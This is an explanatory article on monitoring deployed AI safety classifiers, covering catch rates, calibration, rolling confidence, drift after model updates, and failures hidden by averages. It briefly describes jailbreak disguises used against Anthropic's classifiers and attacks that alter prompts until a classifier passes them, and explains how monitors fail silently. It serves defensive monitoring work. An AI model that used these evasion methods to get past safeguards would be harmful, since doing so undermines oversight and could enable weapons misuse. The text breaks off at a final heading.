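# Metrics and alert thresholds for monitoring deployed AI safeguards

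## How a deployed AI safeguard works and how it degrades

An AI safeguard is a component that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and can block, limit or report them. In products that run on large language models, it is often a classifier, a second and usually cheaper model that estimates how likely a conversation is to be harmful. Companies use these classifiers to stop people from getting, for example, instructions for synthesizing a nerve agent from a chatbot. A classifier can lose half its effect while still scoring every request, blocking something every few minutes and logging no errors. Monitoring a safeguard means computing metrics from its daily operation that would change if it became less effective, and deciding in advance how large a change should trigger an alert.

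### One exchange, from score to log entry

A safeguard usually checks an exchange, meaning a user's prompt together with the model's response. It gives each exchange a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The operator chooses a blocking threshold, such as 0.5, and the safeguard flags any exchange that scores at or above it and lets the rest through. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists several actions that can follow a flag on the company's Claude models: adding instructions that steer the response, stopping the response entirely, warning the account holder, or closing the account. An alert threshold, by contrast, is the value of a dashboard metric, such as flags per day, at which the operators get a warning about the safeguard itself.

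Production systems add stages to this scheme. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to give out information it should withhold, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As the model generates a response, a linear probe scores the text so far using a weighted sum of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes. A moving average keeps one odd word from triggering a flag. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets that far. The final score for these exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both as logits,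 an unbounded scale on which 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5.

In a hypothetical example with a blocking threshold of 0.5, the probe gives a logit of 2.0 and the classifier gives −1.0. Their weighted sum is 0.65, which converts to a score of 0.66, so the exchange is blocked. If the classifier gives −3.0 instead, the weighted sum is −0.25, the score is 0.44, and the exchange goes through. If the probe scores a harmful exchange below the first threshold, the exchange never reaches the classifier, so no later stage can correct the probe's mistake.

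A useful log entry records more than the verdict. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends recording system and model versions, configuration, observations, authorisation decisions, interventions, timing and outcome. For a text classifier, the equivalent entry contains the score at each stage, the threshold in force, the verdict, the action taken, the model and safeguard versions, and confirmation that the check finished. No such log records whether the exchange was in fact harmful, which is the most important information.

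### Catches, misses and missing labels

A harmful exchange that the safeguard flags is a catch, and a harmful exchange that goes through is a miss. A harmless exchange that the safeguard flags is a false positive. The catch rate is the share of truly harmful exchanges that the safeguard flags; machine-learning papers call it recall, or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful in the first place, and the flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the safeguard flags, rightly or wrongly. One equation connects them:

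flag rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

A hypothetical chat service, with invented figures, handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Its safeguard has a blocking threshold of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The catch rate is 95% at launch and later falls to 50%.

| Per day | At launch | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
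| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 50% |
| Catches | 95 | 50 |
| Misses | 5 | 50 |
| False positives | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| All flags | about 1,095 | about 1,050 |

Misses rise tenfold, while the total number of flags, which is what the operator can count, falls by about 4%.

To fill in the rows for catches and misses, someone has to label each exchange as truly harmful or not. This is feasible for flagged exchanges, because a team can read a thousand a day and users tend to complain when their harmless requests are refused. It is nearly impossible for unflagged exchanges, because people who obtain weapons instructions don't report it. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges every day, they would find a miss about once every 200 days at launch and about once every 20 days in the degraded state. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal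 Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal without labels, and that periodic offline evaluation may find the problem only after days or weeks. If the harm happens outside the service and nobody traces it back, the exchange is never labelled.

Careful review of the flags does not reveal the catch rate either. Suppose staff read every flag and count 95 catches a day one week and 50 a day a month later. The catch rate may have roughly halved, or about half as many people may have attempted misuse. Flags alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because the base rate and the catch rate appear in the equation above only as a product.

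### What a refusal rate of 0.05% leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues tested their finished system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard scores live traffic without acting on it. The flag rate, defined as the proportion of queries refused, was 0.05%. Anthropic's post on the system gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. The two rates are nearly equal when harmful traffic is very rare (0.11% and 0.10% in the invented service), but they are different quantities, and an operator who puts the number on a dashboard should know which one it is.

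Under either definition, the figure does not count misses, so a safeguard that never flagged anything would score a perfect 0%. In the same paper, the system with the lowest refusal rate did not have the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities. The previous generation of classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic, an intermediate two-stage version 0.036%, and the final system 0.050%. Red-teamers paid by Anthropic to attack the systems found 0.019, 0.009 and 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, respectively.

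The evidence about misses comes from that red-teaming. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is a good result, but it only measures how hard it was for these attackers to break this version. It does not measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed in December 2025, and nobody counted them.

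### Leading and lagging indicators

Confirmed incidents, police enquiries and press reports are lagging indicators because they appear only after harm has occurred, sometimes long after. In thirty days, the degraded safeguard lets through 1,500 harmful exchanges, compared with 150 at launch, and there may still be no report of harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains that a clean record proves little because it may result from limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

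Leading indicators change earlier. For robots, the survey lists rising uncertainty, more frequent activation of safety filters and more frequent human intervention, any of which can show that safety margins are shrinking even though no single event counts as a failure. For a classifier, comparable indicators include a shift in the scores, a growing number of exchanges without a verdict, or a known harmful test example that no longer triggers a flag. These early signs are ambiguous. A jump in flags can mean that the safeguard has begun to block harmless requests or that it is stopping an attack. Which indicator gives early warning depends on what has gone wrong, and there are at least four possibilities.

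### Four kinds of degradation

Ordinary traffic can change without anyone trying to evade the safeguard. For example, a chatbot that launched in English opens in Brazil, and its classifier, which was trained on little Portuguese, gives harmful Portuguese requests scores around 0.3. Leong lists gradual change in language and the mixing of several languages among the ways that later inputs come to differ from those used to calibrate the classifier. Even a modest change can make a blocking threshold wrong for new data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, thresholds meant to produce 10% false alarms produced 18.7–20.0% on the test portion of one benchmark. One monitor there had an AUROC of 0.922 (the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing), but at the threshold meant for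 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 positive cases. The sample is small and a benchmark is not live traffic, but the example shows that a monitor can rank cases well and still have its threshold in the wrong place.

A safeguard can degrade when the underlying model is updated and the safeguard is not. A probe, for example, goes on applying weights that engineers fitted to the old model's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of model update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 1–3% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. It fell that far in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.

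AUROC understates the problem because it ignores the threshold. Suppose harmless exchanges score between 0.3 and 0.4 and harmful ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and an update lowers every score by 0.3. The ranking is still perfect, but most harmful exchanges now fall below a threshold of 0.5 and go through. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested for this kind of failure in 18 comparisons across 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In ten comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, in the worst case from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would have passed all 18. So an update most often made these probes too strict, which users notice. In the one dangerous case, false positives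 fell to under a tenth of their former level, so a simple count of flags would also have dropped, making the failure easier to detect. Duan notes that safeguards that work on text alone are easier to carry from one model to the next. The first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ lacks this advantage because it is a probe on activations.

Attackers adapt to a safeguard by learning which wordings fail and by repeating and sharing those that succeed. Anthropic's previous classifiers judged prompts and responses separately, so attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the response look innocent by itself. Others scattered a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Such disguises can also make the model less accurate. Under two of these attacks, its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions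 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues took the gap between those two results to suggest that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Measured robustness also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty programme for their two-stage version found five high-risk vulnerabilities, but no single attack that got the model to answer every target question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers outside the programme, with automated tools and considerable effort, did find universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work consistently across many questions.

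A safeguard can fail because its check is skipped, times out or returns an invalid verdict. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for Azure OpenAI, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The response carries the usual success code, and only an error message inside it shows that no filtering took place. An invalid verdict is even harder to spot when the software replaces it with a default score, as Leong found with some reasoning models used as monitors.

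The same fall in the catch rate can therefore affect the number of flags differently, depending on its cause. If the invented service's check ran on only 53% of exchanges, its catch rate would also be 50%, but false positives would drop to about 530 a day and total flags to under 600, which anyone watching the flag count would notice. In the table's degraded state, false positives stay at about 1,000 a day. Attackers who have learned to keep their scores below 0.5 would produce that pattern, because the scores of everyone else's exchanges do not change.

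## What rolling confidence measures and when it misleads

Nobody labels most exchanges, but the log contains a score for each one, and the score implies an estimate of how likely the verdict is to be wrong. A classifier that scores an exchange at 0.55 flags it, but that score implies a 45% chance that the exchange is harmless. Averaging these estimates over recent traffic takes almost no compute. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists prediction confidence among the quantities that practitioners track when they have no labels.

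### Definition

If p is the score and the blocking threshold is 0.5, the classifier's confidence in its verdict is max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two numbers. Rolling confidence is the mean of this quantity over a rolling window, here the most recent n exchanges:

rolling confidence = (1/n) × [max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + … + max(pₙ, 1 − pₙ)]

Scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.97 give confidences of 0.98, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.85. This mean always lies between 0.5 and 1. Scores of 0.03 and 0.97 both give a confidence of 0.97, so a safeguard that confidently passes everything can have the same rolling confidence as one that confidently blocks everything.

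If the blocking threshold is not 0.5, confidence should be calculated as p for flagged exchanges and 1 − p for the rest, instead of max(p, 1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. For example, a threshold of 0.8 lets through an exchange that scores 0.7. The classifier's confidence in that verdict is 0.3, but max(p, 1 − p) gives 0.7.

Some safeguards do not output a probability. Guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to moderate prompts and responses, generate a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied a softmax to the model's logits for the two label words, which converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. Logits of 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give p = 0.95 for "unsafe".

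### The argument for watching it

The case for rolling confidence has two premises. One is that confidence tracks correctness, so that verdicts given with 95% confidence are right more often than verdicts given with 60%. The other is that this relationship survives drift. If both hold, a fall in rolling confidence shows that accuracy has fallen, and a steady value shows that accuracy has held up. (Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so a few dozen misses among a million exchanges barely affect it.)

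The argument is plausible for some kinds of drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the intuition that a model's uncertainty rises when it encounters unfamiliar patterns, before any labels arrive to confirm the problem. The harmful Portuguese requests in the earlier example scored around 0.3, which is a confidence of only 0.7. If unfamiliar Portuguese also moves the scores of harmless requests towards 0.5, rolling confidence will fall as Brazilian traffic grows, which will warn the operators.

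### Calibration

To read rolling confidence as an estimate of accuracy, an operator needs something stronger than a tendency for confident verdicts to be right. A classifier is calibrated if, among all verdicts it gives with confidence c, a share c is correct. The usual measure of how far a classifier departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts labelled examples into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the examples:

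ECE = Σ (examples in bin ÷ all examples) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A hypothetical classifier with 1,000 labelled exchanges in three bins might look like this:

| Average confidence | Exchanges | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%. Mean confidence is 0.885 and accuracy is 0.825, so an operator who used mean confidence to estimate accuracy would be 6 percentage points too optimistic. That error can differ from the ECE. If a classifier is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in another, the gaps can cancel in the mean while the ECE stays large. Mean confidence then matches accuracy only by coincidence, and a change in the mix of traffic can make them differ.

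Real guard models are much worse calibrated than this invented one. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 public datasets and found average ECEs between 11.4% and 28.5%. For several models, most confidences were between 90% and 100%. ECE also varied widely with the data. Llama-Guard's was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. A classifier can also give good verdicts with poorly calibrated confidences. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%, a measure that rewards both catching harmful prompts and avoiding false positives.

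Operators can reduce this error with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant chosen on labelled examples. A constant above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5 without changing their order. The correction works only on data similar to those examples, so it does not ensure that the premise about drift holds.

### An experiment with drifting embeddings

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested that premise in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They sampled 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million news-site comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. They kept 2,000 of the sampled comments for testing. Two language models, Qwen-0.6B and Qwen-4B-Instruct, turned each comment into an embedding, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers that represents the text. The researchers scaled every embedding to length 1 and trained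 a logistic regression on the results. This simple classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it into a probability.

They then froze the classifier and disturbed the test embeddings to imitate an update of the underlying model. In separate versions, they added random (Gaussian) noise, added the same vector to every embedding, or rotated the embeddings. A parameter σ set the size of the disturbance, and they rescaled the embeddings to length 1 afterwards.

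Without drift, the classifiers ranked the comments well, with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90. The AUROC fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01, but it was close to chance above 0.02. It was 0.4975 at σ = 0.028 and stayed between about 0.50 and 0.52 as σ rose further. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, and that when the classifier gave a confidence of 90%, it was right 56% of the time. ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. The caption of one of their figures gives 6.1% and 26.9% instead, but both pairs show a large loss of calibration.

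They also concluded that alignment training makes models harder to safeguard, because toxic and non-toxic comments were less clearly separated in the instruction-tuned model's embeddings. That comparison is weak because the models differ in size as well as training.

### Why confidence stays high

A logistic regression divides the space of embeddings in two with a flat boundary. It classifies embeddings on the side where the weighted sum, or logit, is positive as "toxic" and those on the other side as "not toxic". Confidence depends only on how far an embedding lies from the boundary, not on whether it is on the correct side.

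Suppose a toxic comment has a logit of 2, so its score and confidence are both 0.88. If drift lowers the logit by 4, to −2, the score falls to 0.12 and the comment passes as harmless, but confidence is still 0.88. Random noise moves many embeddings across the boundary in this way, and it doesn't particularly tend to leave them close to it. Confidence would fall reliably only if drift pulled embeddings towards the boundary.

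Rolling confidence can rise during a failure. In the earlier example, harmless exchanges score between 0.3 and 0.4, and an update lowers every score by 0.3. The typical harmless exchange's score falls from 0.35 to 0.05, so its confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.95. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, rolling confidence rises sharply on the same day that most harmful exchanges begin to go through. People who tune their wording against a classifier can also get it to pass harmful requests with high confidence.

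### Whether the failure was silent

Sahoo and colleagues call these failures silent and write that monitoring average confidence will not reliably detect them, but their numbers support this only for alarms with a fixed threshold. A fixed floor of 0.7 would have missed the fall to 0.73, while an alarm that compares current confidence with its past value would have fired immediately. Individual confidences lie between 0.5 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.25, and the difference between two averages of 2,000 comments each has a standard error of at most 0.008. The fall of 0.12 is at least 15 times that. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) applied change detection to streams of model confidences for cases where no labels arrive, and other tests compare the whole distribution of scores.

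Operators could not have told from the alarm how bad the failure was. In the experiment, mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73 and accuracy was 51.7%, close to chance. Mean confidence can fall by the same amount when traffic simply becomes more ambiguous and the classifier stays calibrated, but accuracy is then 73%. That case calls for some attention, while the failure in the experiment calls for taking the classifier out of service. A small labelled sample can distinguish the two. On a balanced test set like this one, 100 labelled comments measure accuracy with a standard error of about 5 points, and the two cases are 21 points apart.

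### How large the drift was

The paper's abstract equates σ = 0.02 with an angular drift of about 1 degree, which makes the classifiers look extremely fragile. The formulas in its appendix support that figure for drift that adds a single vector of length 0.02 to an embedding of length 1, which turns the embedding by at most about 1.1 degrees. The figure is wrong for Gaussian drift, which adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The total length of that noise is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the embedding turns by about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. A typical coordinate of the embedding is only about 0.033, and the noise is more than half as large.

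The 1-degree version adds the same vector to every embedding, which adds the same amount to every logit. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 alters this only slightly, so the order of the comments, and therefore the AUROC, should hardly change. But Sahoo and colleagues report that all three types of drift brought AUROC down to 0.46–0.52 at the maximum setting, which is hard to reconcile with their formulas.

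Their mathematical explanation of the cliff is also incomplete. For Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02, they take a typical logit of 1 and derive logit noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would reverse only about 5% of verdicts with that logit. The real classifier was probably more sensitive because it used standardised embeddings, which divide each coordinate by its spread in the training data. That spread is typically 0.033 or less, so the division magnifies the noise.

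The figures for confident errors are also inconsistent. An accuracy of 51.7% leaves 48.3% of comments misclassified, and 72% of those is 34.8% of all comments. Sahoo and colleagues give 38.4%, which would be 80% of the errors. The digits may be transposed, or the two numbers may come from different drift settings. The mean confidence of 0.73 is also hard to reconcile with these figures. If 72% of errors had confidences spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, and the rest were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, the wrong verdicts would average 0.83. The correct ones would then have to average about 0.64, and there is no obvious reason why a classifier performing near chance should have lower confidence in its correct verdicts. On any of these readings, about a third or more of the test comments were misclassified with high confidence, but the exact percentages are not reliable enough to use as design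 values.

### Real updates and real drift

Added noise is a stand-in for a model update, and real updates may behave differently, according to the paper's appendix. The available evidence suggests they are usually milder. In Duan's tests of frozen probes, the median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.006 after quantisation and between −0.037 and −0.057 after fine-tuning. AUROC fell below 0.70 in 13.75% of the fine-tuned cases and in none of the 840 quantised ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes from base models to their successors, including distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, and found the probes reusable as judged by AUROC. Shire and Kim point out that, at the default threshold, harmless prompts that sound harmful trigger the probes more often on the distilled models.

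Fine-tuning the guard model itself can cause severe failures. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that after three guard models were fine-tuned on entirely harmless data, the refusal rate of one of them, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0%, and all of its outputs became ambiguous. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier every time the underlying model is updated. Duan's results suggest that it is usually enough to test the classifier on labelled examples after each update and retrain it only if it fails.

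Drift in the traffic itself can be harder to see than an update because it has no start date. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) followed a classifier trained on Telegram data from January and used unchanged until May. The researchers tracked 1 − max(p, 1 − p), averaged over incoming messages. Converted into mean confidence, the results were:

| Month | Mean confidence | True accuracy |
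|---|---|---|
| January | 0.788 | 0.866 |
| February | 0.768 | 0.760 |
| March | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| April | 0.758 | 0.691 |
| May | 0.758 | 0.654 |

Accuracy fell by 21 points and mean confidence by 3. The classifier was underconfident in January and overconfident by May, and the two values crossed in February, when it looked almost perfectly calibrated. After March, mean confidence stopped falling while accuracy continued to drop. A Reddit classifier trained on 2019 data showed a similar pattern. By 2023, its error had risen from 15.3% to 34.5%, while its mean confidence had fallen only from 0.759 to 0.732. With thousands of messages, an operator of the first classifier would probably have noticed the 0.03 drop in mean confidence between January and May, but would have seen no change between April and May.

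### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compared several ways of estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. The simplest uses mean confidence as the estimate. Another takes the accuracy measured on labelled data and subtracts the fall in mean confidence since then. In the embedding experiment, both methods would have estimated accuracy at about 73%, which is about 21 points too high.

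Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates the error rate by counting low-confidence exchanges instead of averaging confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled exchanges wrong. The operator finds the confidence level below which exactly 100 of those exchanges fall, say 0.72. This cut-off is separate from the blocking threshold. If 180 of the next 1,000 unlabelled exchanges have a confidence below 0.72, ATC estimates the new error rate at 18%. The method assumes that the share of exchanges below the cut-off continues to match the share of errors, but it does not require a confidence of 0.72 to mean a 72% chance of being right.

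Garg and colleagues tested ATC on a shifted version of Civil Comments, the same corpus Sahoo and colleagues used. Mean confidence misjudged accuracy by 16.8 points on average, or 11.0 after temperature scaling, while ATC was off by 7.1. Across their image and text datasets, ATC's estimates were typically two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. ATC did worse on images of subgroups absent from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal. Its better variant was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points on average there, compared with 21.6 to 29.9 for mean confidence, even after temperature scaling.

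Garg and colleagues proved that no refinement can make such a method work for every kind of drift. Unlabelled data show how the inputs have changed, but the error rate also depends on which inputs are harmful, and that can differ even when the inputs change in the same way. If questions about pesticides triple in April, the cause may be gardeners or people looking for poisons. A classifier that passes all these questions is nearly always right in the first case and often wrong in the second, although the text and the scores could be the same in both. Every estimate made without labels therefore rests on an assumption about how the data changed.

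Confidence-based estimates assume that the relation between text and harm stays fixed, which is a dangerous assumption for a safeguard. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* identifies a change in that relation, called concept drift, as the point where these estimates break down; methods that track gradual change can handle some drift, but not abrupt change. The jailbreak that renamed chemical reagents "food flavorings" caused an abrupt change. Before attackers adopted the phrase, a text about food flavorings was almost certainly harmless. Afterwards, the classifier's confidence in such texts stayed the same, but its classifications were sometimes wrong.

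Operators can avoid part of the problem by keeping the inputs fixed. Shire and Kim stored a set of prompts known to be harmless, scored them again after each model update, and used the mean and standard deviation of the new scores to estimate the false-positive rate. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. An update that raises the mean by one standard deviation raises that share to about 9%. In the first phase of their tests, this check detected 91.8% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and it correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. The check isolates the effect of the update because the prompts do not change, but this also means it cannot detect drift in the traffic. It does not measure misses because the stored prompts are all harmless.

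### Agreement between models as a substitute

Some classifiers don't output a confidence score. For example, many US hospitals use commercial software that checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain and returns only a yes or a no. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe the Ensembled Monitoring Model, which they built at Stanford to monitor such software without access to its internals. They trained five neural networks to detect the same condition. Each network examines the scan independently, and the percentage of the five that agree with the commercial software is the measure of confidence in its answer.

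They tested the system on 2,919 scans, with these results for one commercial product:

| | Product correct | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Agreement was therefore informative about correctness. At least one network disagreed in 77% of the errors, and all five agreed in the other 23%. Missed bleeds are the nearest equivalent of a safeguard's misses. Fang and colleagues' breakdown into positive and negative cases matches their totals if it refers to the product's verdicts. On that reading, the product missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, and all five networks agreed with it on 117 of them. These were mostly very subtle bleeds, which are difficult for any network trained on similar scans.

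The benefit also depended on how common bleeds were. When the product reported no bleed and none of the five networks agreed, a second look by a radiologist improved accuracy by 3.4% if 30% of patients had a bleed, with unnecessary reviews in 1.1% of cases. If 5% of patients had a bleed, accuracy improved by 0.41% and unnecessary reviews rose to 1.4%. The trade-off would be far worse for a safeguard for which one exchange in ten thousand is harmful.

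The approach also requires training several networks on labelled scans. Fang and colleagues used up to 18,370 scans, with little further gain beyond about 10,000, and found that four or five networks worked best. They suggest tracking agreement over days or months to detect a decline in the product's performance, which would directly replace rolling confidence, but they did not test this. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief on the same system, adds that uncertainty is only one part of oversight, since flawed input data and poor image quality can also undermine performance.

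For text classifiers, agreement between models has a mixed record as a way to estimate accuracy. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates a classifier's error rate from how often it disagrees with a second one trained on the same data. On Civil Comments, the estimate was off by 16.7 points, no better than raw mean confidence. Two classifiers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so they can agree when both are wrong.

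Pairs of classifiers that differed more from each other did better in Leong's experiments with individual attacks. A program targeting only one safety classifier altered harmful prompts until that classifier scored them as safe. A second classifier, Llama Guard, still flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that got past the first. In a separate test on two related models, an attacker who had full access to both and accounted for the second got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

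## How averages hide failures in the tail

Averaging a safeguard's confidence over a million exchanges would hide most of the failures that matter, even if that confidence were perfectly calibrated. The tail of a distribution is the small share of cases with the most extreme values, such as the lowest confidences or the slowest checks, and it may contain nearly all the serious failures. An average gives every case the same weight, so a few bad cases barely move it. An average can also hide failures that are brief, that affect only one group of users, or that coincide with a change in the mix of traffic.

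### Rare failures

When the catch rate in the invented chat service falls from 95% to 50%, daily flags drop from about 1,095 to 1,050. Counts of independent rare events vary by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their mean, which is 33 here. The drop of 45 is therefore about 1.4 standard deviations, and a safeguard still catching 95% would produce a count that low about once every 12 days.

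Mean confidence changes even less. Suppose each of the 45 newly missed exchanges used to score 0.95 and now scores 0.45. The classifier's confidence in its verdict falls from 0.95 to 0.55 on each exchange, a total loss of 18. Across 1,000,000 exchanges, mean confidence drops by 0.000018. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the daily mean varies by about 0.00005 by chance, nearly three times that drop.

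The change in a mean equals the share of cases affected times the average change among them. In the embedding experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, mean confidence fell visibly because the drift disturbed every comment. Here the failure affects only 0.0045% of exchanges.

### Brief failures

An average over time can hide a short failure. Suppose a check normally catches 95% of harmful exchanges, which arrive evenly through the day, and it stops working for one hour. The mean catch rate is (23 × 95% + 1 × 0%) ÷ 24, or 91%, over 24 hours and 94.9% over 30 days. An operator who set an alert threshold of 90% on either figure would get no warning, although the check missed every harmful exchange in that hour.

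Graphing software can average data without the operator's knowledge. Hartmann calls this effect spike erosion in *Statistics for Engineers*. A month of per-minute data has more than 40,000 points, which is more than the number of pixels across a graph, so the software plots the mean of each group of minutes. In his example, zooming out shrinks a spike from 0.8 to 0.35. Plotting the maximum of each group preserves the spike but loses the typical values.

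Even one-minute summaries can mislead. Brooker (2017) imagines a computer whose processor works at full capacity for one second in every minute and is idle for the other 59. Its mean usage is 1.7%, its median is 0% and its 99th percentile is 100%. None of these figures shows the pattern, but a graph of usage in each second would.

### Failures in one group

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a hypothetical robot fleet that completes 88%, 86% and 72% of its tasks at three sites. If each site does an equal share of the work, the fleet average is 82%, which doesn't match the rate at any site. If the third site did only 10% of the work and the others 45% each, the average would be 85.5%, almost as high as the rates at the two better sites. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting a fleet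 average together with the site figures and the weights used to calculate it.

The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard that fails in one language. If 5 of the 100 daily harmful exchanges are in Portuguese and the classifier misses all 5 but catches 95% of the rest, the overall catch rate is 90.25%.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a production safeguard at Uber that keeps customer-facing AI agents within their intended job. On a benchmark they built, the team first tested a language model that had only a general description of each agent. Its overall accuracy of 85.7% did not show which kind of request needed work. It caught 92.6% of attacks but only 57.3% of requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking agent to book a hotel. A version with a list of forbidden requests caught 87.2% of attacks and just 14.5% of out-of-scope requests. A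 list of permitted requests, revised once after the team studied the errors, raised the two rates to 97.0% and 93.5%.

### A changing mix

An average can also change when no group's performance does. Yang and colleagues divide a robot fleet's work into four scenarios with different success rates. In the table below, "60% at 0.98" means a scenario accounts for 60% of the work and the robots succeed in 98% of that work. The first two columns of figures come from their example, and the last changes it so that performance in one scenario gets worse.

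| Scenario | At release | Harder mix | Masked failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% at 0.98 | 40% at 0.98 | 80% at 0.98 |
| B | 20% at 0.95 | 25% at 0.95 | 5% at 0.95 |
| C | 5% at 0.86 | 20% at 0.86 | 5% at 0.73 |
| D | 15% at 0.94 | 15% at 0.94 | 10% at 0.94 |
| Fleet average | 0.962 | 0.9425 | 0.962 |

With the harder mix, the fleet falls below a service target of 0.95 even though the robots do every task as well as before. With the masked failure, success in scenario C drops by 13 points, but the average doesn't change because the fleet also does more easy work.

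To detect a shift in the mix, Yang and colleagues compare each scenario's current share of the work with its share at release:

workload divergence = ½ × Σ |current share − share at release|

The result lies between 0 (same mix) and 1 (no overlap). For the harder mix it is ½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0) = 0.20. The masked failure also gives 0.20, so the measure shows that the average is no longer comparable with its old value, but not whether anything has gone wrong. Yang and colleagues likewise write that divergence is not itself a measure of risk.

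Attackers can change the mix of harmful traffic very quickly. Suppose the degraded safeguard catches 50 of 100 harmful exchanges a day. A well-known jailbreak then spreads on social media and brings 200 more attempts a day, all of which the safeguard catches. The catch rate rises from 50% to 83%, but the safeguard still misses 50 exchanges a day.

### What DriftGuard detected

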